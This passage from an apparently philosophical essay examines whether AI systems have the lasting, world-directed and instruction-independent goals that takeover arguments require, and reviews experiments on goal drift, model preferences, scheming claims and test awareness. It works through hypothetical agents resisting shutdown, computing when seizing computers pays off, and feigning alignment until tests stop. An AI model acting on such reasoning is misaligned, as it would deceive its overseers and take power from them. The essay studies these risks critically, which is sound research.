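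Carlsmith pays most attention to competing desires, which he says he had treated too vaguely in earlier work. He imagines an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. Whether she does it depends on how likely she is to succeed, how much she wants the money if she has to spend it on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how happy she is with her present life. These factors combine roughly as follows:

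p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is her chance of success, A is the value of the money to her, I is how much she minds what she must do to get it, F is how bad failure would be, and S is the value of carrying on as normal. Suppose A is 30, I is 8, F is 20 and S is 10. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is 1, which is less than S, so she keeps her job even though the money would be very useful. If she were certain to succeed, the left side would be 22, and she would steal.

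Carlsmith thinks classic arguments about AI takeover could ignore most of these factors because they imagined a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system has almost no reason to fear failure, and it can avoid any methods it objects to because plenty of others are available. It therefore has a reason to take over as long as it prefers having power to the best alternative. If a system could easily fail, we need to know much more about what it wants before we can say whether it has a reason to try.

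### Systems that meet the criterion without such a goal

The interpretivist criterion includes none of these four requirements. For example, Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* says that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex base model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. (Frankish would disagree, since he thinks the design stance does at least as well.) If Dung is right, such a model meets the criterion. Its goal also persists, because the model has it whenever anyone runs it. No instruction can change the goal, because to a base model an instruction is just more text to continue. But the goal isn't about the world. To achieve it when given the start of a nursery rhyme, the model only has to assign a high probability to the words that come next.

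A defender of instrumental convergence might answer that even this goal gives the model a reason to seek power. With more computers it could make better predictions, and if it controlled what people wrote, it could make their text easy to predict by having them write only the letter A. This follows if the model wants all its future predictions to be as accurate as possible, by any means, but not if it only wants to give the most accurate prediction it can for the text in front of it. These desires lead to different behaviour only when a less accurate prediction now would make later text easier to predict. That never happens in pretraining, because the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Pretraining therefore can't have favoured the more dangerous desire.

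A chess program also has no goal about the world. In the comments on *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, one reader points out that a chess program will do nothing to stop an opponent who turns over the board or swaps the pieces. The reader thinks that if the program wants to win, we can infer nothing about a system's real-world behaviour from the fact that it wants something. If the program doesn't want to win, the reader concludes that a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything. An interpretivist should say that it does want to win, since attributing this desire to it predicts its moves so well. But the desire is for a certain position in the game, so it doesn't help us predict how the program will treat the physical board or the person opposite.

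A language-model agent that books a train ticket has a goal about the world. It wants a seat on a real train, and it may try several websites to get one. But once it has the ticket, attributing that desire no longer predicts anything. A longer task would make the desire last, though the desire might still depend on instructions. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep the shop's website online for a year. We can predict a year of repairs by attributing to the agent a desire for the site to stay online. Then the shop closes, the owner tells the agent to stop, and it stops at once. It would have been more accurate to say that the agent wanted the site to stay online for as long as the owner did, which gives it no reason to resist the owner.

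| System and what it wants | Lasts? | Concerns the world? | Independent of instructions? | Outweighs competing desires? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model: accurate predictions | Yes | No | Yes | It has no others |
| Chess program: to win | Yes, in every game | No | Yes | It has no others |
| Booking agent: a train ticket | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Website agent: to keep the site online | Yes, for a year | Yes | No | Unknown |
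| Thorstad: money | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paperclip maker: paperclips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Attributing beliefs and desires helps to predict everything in the table, but only the imaginary paperclip maker has the kind of goal that Dung's argument requires.

### Does finishing long tasks require wanting something?

Soares's post argues from behaviour to dangerous goals in a different way. In 2023, AI systems were bad at long tasks and didn't seem to want very much, and Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. Long projects keep running into obstacles that nobody could have planned for, so a system that finishes one must keep returning to its target whatever happens. Soares says that such a system wants the target "in the behaviorist sense". An interpretivist can accept this, and it implies that agents which now complete a week's work have desires that last about a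 week.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that this is not the kind of wanting that matters for AI risk. If a system finds good ways to get whatever its prompt asks for, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. Christiano thinks "want" is used in two senses when someone claims that any system which completes a long task wanted to complete it, and then that any system which wants something will undermine safety measures. His criticism applies equally to the move from step 2 to step 3.

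One reader defended Soares by arguing that even if a language model has no worrying desires by itself, the model and a program that repeatedly asks it for the next step towards some target may together be well described as wanting that target. Developers will also tend to give such systems more freedom, because this makes them better at overcoming obstacles. This is a fair point, and an interpretivist should be willing to treat the larger system as the agent. But the target is still written in a prompt or program that somebody can edit. For Dung's argument to apply, the system would have to prevent people from editing the target.

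A system might want something without trying to keep itself going. One reader compared many human desires to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and simply closes when they aren't. Someone replied that the owner probably has deeper goals that persist, such as earning money and providing for a family. A language-model agent's desire to finish a task might similarly serve a deeper goal, but we can't tell whether it does just from the fact that the agent finishes tasks.

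### What an interpretivist can say in reply

Interpretivists can fairly reply that their view is only an account of what it is to have a goal, and that the evidence determines which goals a system has. They can attribute a lasting goal about the world to a system if doing so gives better predictions. The mistake in the four-step argument is to treat evidence that a system has some goal as evidence that it has a goal of the dangerous kind. Interpretivists need further evidence for step 3, because a week of good work fits several different goals.

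If a lasting goal about the world best predicts a system's behaviour, the system is dangerous whatever desires really are. However, an interpretation can be very accurate overall and fail where it matters most. Suppose a system takes a million actions a year, and only one of them would give it a real chance of escaping human control. We could interpret the system as wanting to be helpful, or as wanting to escape and waiting for a good opportunity. These interpretations may both predict the other 999,999 actions correctly. Dung points out that a system planning a takeover would have good reason to seem aligned until it was ready. A test of whether attributions predict behaviour "well enough" must therefore give extra weight to rare, high-stakes situations, which observers may have to create on purpose.

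Another reply is that even a goal with a deadline can give a system a reason to resist shutdown. If a coding agent wants the tests to pass by this evening and nobody else will finish the work, it has to stay on until then. If someone tries to switch it off at noon, that desire counts in favour of taking any chance to prevent the shutdown.

But a goal like this gives the agent much less reason to take power. Suppose the tests have a 95% chance of passing if the agent keeps working, a 99% chance if it takes over the company's computers, and no chance if it tries to take them over and fails. Even if it has no other desires, it should try only if its chance of success is above 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 96%. Suppose instead that a paperclip maker can make a million paperclips by ordinary means, a trillion if it takes power, and none if it tries and fails. It should try if its chance of success is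 better than one in a million.

Power adds little when ordinary work will almost certainly achieve the goal, but this is reassuring only while taking power is difficult. If the coding agent could take over the computers without risk, the extra four percentage points in its chance of success would be reason enough to do so, unless it also had a desire not to. Developers could thus make a system safer by giving it limited tasks, but its safety would depend more on its other desires as it became more powerful.

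A system can become easier to predict from beliefs and desires without its goals becoming any broader. When programmers improve a weak chess program, an observer who works out the best move can predict its play much more reliably, but the program is no more likely to stop anyone from turning over the board. This is a problem for interpretivists who might say that agency comes in degrees, so that better prediction means more agency and therefore more danger. Greater skill does make a system more dangerous if it has a world-directed goal. Dung's account of agency separates skill from goals better than a single scale does, because it scores planning and autonomy separately. Dung also warns that systems with little autonomy or efficacy might find ways to get more. That is a reason to watch for changes, but a system that deliberately seeks more autonomy must already want something that autonomy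 would help it get.

Finally, AI could cause a catastrophe without being an agent. People could use a powerful tool to attack others, just as a computer virus with no goals can destroy machinery that its makers chose. Dung adds that somebody might build a system to disempower humanity, perhaps as terrorism. Such a system would do what its designers wanted, so by Dung's definition it would be aligned, and the five premises don't cover it. Dung mentions this possibility as the main reason the argument gives only a lower bound on the risk. These dangers are serious, but they need separate arguments, and they aren't evidence that a misaligned system would seek power for its own ends.

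### Do other theories of desire do better?

The inference from desires to persistent goals about the world is weak under representationalism as well as interpretivism. Representationalists hold that real desires are states inside a system, so they may think that finding such a state would be better evidence of danger than predicting behaviour is. Goldstein and Levinstein apply four theories of what makes an internal state represent something: it carries information about the thing, the thing causes it in the right way, its structure mirrors the thing's structure, or it has the function of tracking the thing. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions of all four, but none of these theories requires a represented goal to last or to be about the world. For example, when Claude prepared to end a line of verse with "rabbit", it may well have represented its target, but the plan lasted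 only until the end of the line.

More demanding accounts of agency have the same limitation. A chess program can meet Dung's stricter standard of goal-directedness by evaluating the positions its moves lead to, but this doesn't make its goal any broader.

Davidson's and Lewis's versions of interpretivism also set higher standards, but these do not support the risk argument. A system that met Davidson's would have many competing desires, any of which could stop it from seeking power. Under Lewis's Principle of Charity, one set of basic values must be able to account for both our desires and the system's, so an observer who followed it would hesitate to attribute an overriding desire for paperclips to anything.

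Dennett's rules can also mislead an observer who is looking for danger. The desires an artefact ought to have are usually the ones its designers intended, so an observer who follows these rules will start by assuming that a system is aligned and change their mind only when its behaviour doesn't fit. This works well for thermostats, but a misaligned system that waits for the right moment to act would fit that assumption until it was too late to stop it. The problem is worse for language models because, as Smith and colleagues point out, nobody has a reliable list of their basic drives to start from instead.

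Representationalists have one practical advantage, since a goal inside the network might be detectable before the system acts on it. If researchers identified the internal activity that represents a goal, and found the same activity during unrelated tasks where nobody had mentioned the goal, that would be evidence that the goal persists and doesn't depend on instructions. An interpretivist could also use such findings to predict the system's behavior.

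### The missing premise

What the four-step argument lacks is a premise about the kind of goals that future systems will have, for example:

> Some capable AI systems will have a misaligned goal about the world that guides them across many tasks, whatever their instructions, and that matters more to them than anything they would have to give up to gain power.

If this is true, and the systems in question can recognise good opportunities to take power, Dung's reasoning applies to them.

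Carlsmith thinks that existing agents already meet many of his conditions on planning and motivation, and that developers will build systems that meet the rest, or come close, because such systems are useful. People will want AI to help a company grow over the next five years, or to manage their retirement savings. A system might also acquire a distant goal by accident, for instance by learning a version of harmlessness that covers harm in the far future. But Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about the future without any time limit, and he finds it much less clear that AI systems' desires overall would favour taking power.

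These commercial incentives support only part of the premise. A company that wants help for five years needs an agent with a lasting goal about the world, but the agent must also change course when the company changes its plans. Developers therefore have good reason to make an agent's goals depend on its instructions. If a system's goals don't depend on its instructions, something probably went wrong in training.

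Thorstad doubts that training will go wrong badly enough to make a system dangerous. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that no harm to people could outweigh it. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely in a language model because it understands what people mean much better than the simple game-playing systems in most examples of goals going wrong. He told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds.

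This exchange is some evidence against the fear that a powerful system would take a badly worded instruction literally. It is weak evidence about what the system wants, because GPT-4o only had to write the right answer and gave up nothing by doing so. Dung accepts that an advanced system might be better than people at moral reasoning, but argues that it could still lack any motivation to act on its conclusions.

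Stronger evidence would come from behaviour that is hard to explain unless a goal meets each requirement:

- To show that the goal lasts, researchers could look for an agent that favours the same outcome in unrelated tasks without anyone mentioning it.
- A goal about the world should make an agent protect the outcome itself, even when it could complete the task on paper without doing so. A chess program with such a goal would try to stop its opponent from turning over the board.
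- If the goal doesn't depend on instructions, the agent should keep pursuing it after its operators tell it to stop, or try to prevent them from retraining it.
- Researchers could measure how strong the goal is by raising the cost of pursuing it, for example by requiring the agent to deceive someone it otherwise treats honestly.

Resistance to shutdown would be especially easy to misread, because a coding agent might resist only to finish its work. Researchers could let the agent finish, confirm that nobody has another task for it, and then try to switch it off. If it still resisted, its desire to complete the task could not explain why.

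## Experiments on how stable and far-reaching language models' goals are

Experiments on language models' goals mostly test the four requirements (that a goal lasts, concerns the world, doesn't depend on instructions and outweighs competing desires) one or two at a time. Many give the model a goal in the prompt, so they can show how firmly it holds that goal but not whether it has one of its own.

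### How hard models try

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by first measuring what each model could do. Their score places a model's actual result between what it would get by acting at random and what it would get by using its abilities in full:

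goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could from three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Its measurements were typically off by about 10%, but it could repeat them. The researchers also tested each model on measuring alone, and used its errors there to simulate the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the full task. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's towers averaged 17 cm and the simulated towers averaged 18 cm, the model would score (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

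Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still far from the best it could have built.

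Those models and their scores are now out of date, but the method is a good test of how strong a model's desire is. A model that wanted a tall tower more than anything else would have kept measuring. The models may have stopped because of a competing desire, since Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so effort may be a fairly stable trait of a model even when its goal changes with each prompt.

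### Behaviour and internal states in a maze

A model can also fail because it has misread its surroundings and is trying hard to reach the wrong place. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied both what a model did and what its internal activity represented. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move through a grid to a goal square one step at a time, and they showed it the whole grid as text. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

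The model took optimal steps 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but only 66.6% of its steps in full mazes were optimal. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model was heading for the goal, unlike the CoinRun agent, which had learned to move right.

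The researchers then added keys to test how easily they could distract the model from its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. In other grids, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these attempts, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its desire to reach the goal predicted most of its steps, but did not always outweigh this association.

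To find out what the model believed about the grid, the researchers trained a probe to identify what was on each square from the model's internal activity. Using activity from just before the model started reasoning, the probe identified roughly 70% of squares correctly. Its maps showed walls poorly, but they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average.

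These maps explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. An interpretivist can say that in these cases the model wanted to reach the goal but had a false belief about where things were. Overall, though, the real grid predicted the model's behaviour slightly better, since about 87% of all steps were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. The decoded maps did better than the real grid once the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any step to count as right.

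The researchers also tried to read the model's next ten steps from its internal activity. They predicted the next step correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time from activity afterwards, compared with 25% by guessing. They predicted all of the first five steps correctly only 7.3% of the time, though guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. For sequences of five steps or more, activity before reasoning gave better predictions than activity afterwards. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The model seems to start with a rough map and a rough plan, then concentrate on its next step.

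None of this shows that the map guides the model's choices. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity as if the model or the goal had moved, the choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. Even if the map does guide the choices, the goal was a square in a grid, was set by the prompt, and had to last for only one walk.

### Whether a goal survives pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how long goals last over much longer tasks. They explicitly adopted Dennett's intentional stance, judging agents' goals by their behaviour and making no claims about their internal states. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its goal, set in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers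 then used news articles and emails to push it towards the other goal, without ever instructing it to switch. They scored its drift from 0 to 1 by how much less of its budget it put into shares that suited its assigned goal than it did without this pressure.

When the system prompt stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

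In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means of reducing emissions later, then switch to reducing emissions. This tested whether the agent would come to treat profit as an end in itself. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell all the wrong ones.

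The agents that drifted had probably not come to want profit for its own sake. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit rounds with a single meaningless message of the same length, the agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents apparently tended to copy earlier patterns, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. An agent that keeps buying polluting shares because its transcript is full of such purchases is following a habit that a different transcript would change.

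In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted in 30 rounds under pressure. But many did when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 rounds, then another model continued from its transcript for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

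After an agent had maximised profits for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on maximising profits. Qwen3-235B had abandoned profit when it inherited GPT-4o mini's transcript, so the best explanation is that it followed the transcript in both cases. Without that comparison, its persistence could easily pass for evidence of a goal that doesn't depend on instructions.

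Menon and colleagues also had agents prioritize patients in a simulated emergency room and instructed them to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The agents then came under pressure to treat the sickest first, both from the administration's messages and from the deaths of waiting patients. Most of the newer models largely kept to their instructions. If training had given them a desire to help the sickest patients, it was weaker than their tendency to follow the system prompt, at least in a simulation.

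Resistance to drift makes an agent more reliable, but an agent that never drifted would hold on to a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Menon and colleagues point out that inability to stick to a goal currently limits how much harm a deceptive agent could do.

### Are models' values shallow?

Raphaël Millière's *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) offers an explanation of why models are so easy to sway. The norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict. Millière argues that training gives models shallow dispositions to behave in approved ways, without the ability to recognise such conflicts and work out which norm should prevail. Someone who wants a harmful answer can therefore word the request so that being helpful seems to require it. Similar tricks work on people, who can often resist them by thinking the matter over.

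The older fund managers fit this description well. Arike and colleagues found that emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, and less well when they made blunt demands. One appeal argued that the agent could help pension funds by giving up its emissions goal.

Results from later models only partly support Millière's view. Newer models acting as fund managers resisted the same kind of pressure almost perfectly. Reasoning also often helped when they inherited a bad transcript, as one would expect if deliberation protects a goal, whereas Millière had thought that the reasoning models of the time were still vulnerable. But a disposition that survives 30 rounds of emails and then fails when the model is given another agent's transcript is still quite shallow. GPT-5.1 kept to its goal in nearly all of these tests, so training may not inevitably produce shallow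 dispositions, although the tests did not try to elicit harmful answers, which was Millière's main concern.

### Preferences that nobody asked for

The fund managers and block builders got their goals from a prompt. To look for values of the models' own, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two at a time and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, and fitted a scale of values to each model's answers:

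P(model chooses x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

Here μ is how much the model values an outcome on average, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns the result into a probability. If μ is one unit higher for x than for y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Scales like this fitted the larger models better. One sign of coherence is that a model rarely has circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models had them in less than 1%.

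Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values, but they were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is the main concern in takeover arguments.

These preferences seem to meet three of the requirements. They concern the world, they show up across separate conversations, and nobody told the models to have them. But the method reveals very little about how strong they are, because a model gives up nothing by answering "A" instead of "B". Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models used their preferences in open-ended answers, for instance about which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time, but these questions were still hypothetical.

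A common criticism is that measured preferences shift with the wording. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models' answers about values varied greatly with the order of the options and the format of the response, even when the meaning stayed the same. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models preferred equal splits in simple games about dividing money, but that their choices shifted when the games were reframed, for example by hiding the social context. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the effect of order by averaging over both orders of the options in each question. That average may be very stable, but in a particular conversation a model is given only one order.

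Forcing models to choose may also make them look more decisive than they are. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. Asked directly about their preferences, the models gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, because a completely indifferent model would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A much more often than theirs did. But a model can avoid such cycles with preferences that are consistent but slight, and slight preferences would not outweigh much.

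*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested how strong models' preferences are by giving models a chance to work for outcomes they preferred. Zhou and Ackerman ranked outcomes by each of seven models' preferences, including saving the lives of people of various nationalities and enacting various policies. The rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices. The models then entered supposed competitions in writing essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and in translating from Chinese. The prompt said that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which ranked either high or low for that model. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each entry would fund.

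| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first produced the better text, ignoring ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outcome the model ranked high | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" essayist or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

A figure of 50% would mean that the prompts made no difference. The 95% interval for the models' own preferences runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and these preferences had no clear effect for any combination of model and task. The models could have written better texts, since they did when the prompt urged them to. They wrote worse texts for harmful causes, which shows that a consequence can affect how well they work. But the researchers had chosen causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, so this looks like a trained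 aversion rather than a hidden goal. The experiment also has weaknesses, since some of the models were small and a model that doubted whether the sponsor existed would have had no reason to try harder.

Agents with tools have provided some evidence on the other side. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers told models to send money to a recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how often the models tried before giving up. Without being asked to, all the models tried harder for some recipients than for others, and their persistence correlated with how much they said they liked the idea of a donation to that recipient. Zhou and Ackerman summarise *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) as finding that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none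 on how well they performed tasks.

So some models have preferences that affect what they do without instructions, but the effects found so far are modest. An agent gives up almost nothing by making a few more attempts to send a payment. The missing premise in the risk argument requires a preference that a model would still act on when doing so meant giving up something important, such as finishing the user's task or being honest with the user.

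### Scheming and the lessons of ape language

Researchers have also reported models working against their training or oversight, sometimes without being told to. They often call this scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the findings do not justify such mental terms.

The authors, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Stories like this caused great excitement until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers, and found that they had been prompting him without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange.

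Summerfield and colleagues think that many studies of scheming likewise rely on anecdotes and lack proper control conditions. One paper concluded that models often "know" when they are being evaluated, because the models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. They object that a network can distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They also describe a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert but told that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other. They suspect that some frightening results show the same wavering between conflicting goals in a more menacing story.

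Some researchers say privately that they are worried only about future systems, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that the papers make claims about current ones. Others say that a single example is enough to reveal a danger. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and we can find out which only by watching more calls. They concede that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly, and that it is sometimes right to publish early. Another objection is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. They accept that there is a risk but consider it a different one, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

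An interpretivist could add that a mental term needs no further justification if it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives do. This is fair, but the interpretivist then concedes most of the complaint, because someone still has to show that "it wants to avoid modification" predicts more than "it is following its instructions" or "it is playing the part that the story suggests". Showing this requires control conditions. The grid study shows how these can work, since it included identical grids without a key to measure the key's effect. Mario Giulianelli, who led the study, also co-wrote *Lessons from a Chimp*.

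Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster on stage but may behave differently at home. This is a good reason not to attribute the gangster's desires to the model in every conversation. It is less reassuring about the conversation in which the model plays the gangster, because a model acting as an agent may have tools with real effects, unlike the actor's gun, which fires blanks.

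### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Menon and colleagues saw signs of such recognition in some of their agents' transcripts. These agents were assessing their own situation rather than sorting transcripts of other conversations, so the comparison with indoor photographs doesn't apply to them.

Suppose a model behaves well in every test. It may want to be helpful, or it may want something its developers would object to and behave well only when it suspects a test. Assume, for illustration, that a model of the second kind would suspect a test 95% of the time. It would then behave well in 95% of tests, so ten good results in a row would multiply the odds in favour of helpfulness by only 1 ÷ 0.95^10, or about 1.7. If it would never suspect a test, a single good result would rule out the second interpretation.

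Suspecting a test doesn't always change what a model does, since a model can consider that something might be a test without believing that it is one. And if a model is just as suspicious in ordinary use, it may behave as well there as it does in tests, at least until it finds an opportunity that it thinks couldn't be a test.

Recognising a test can also make a model's goals look weaker or worse than they are. Menon and colleagues suggest that an agent which thinks someone is studying it may try to show how adaptable it is by following the user's latest instruction, even if that contradicts its system prompt. Similarly, a model that takes an implausible scenario for fiction may act like a villain because that seems to fit the story.

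The obvious remedy is to keep the task the same and vary whether the model thinks it is being watched. If its behaviour changes, that is evidence of a desire about how it appears to observers. But the comparison needs cases in which the model doesn't suspect it is being watched, and a model that was suspicious in nearly every test would leave few such cases.
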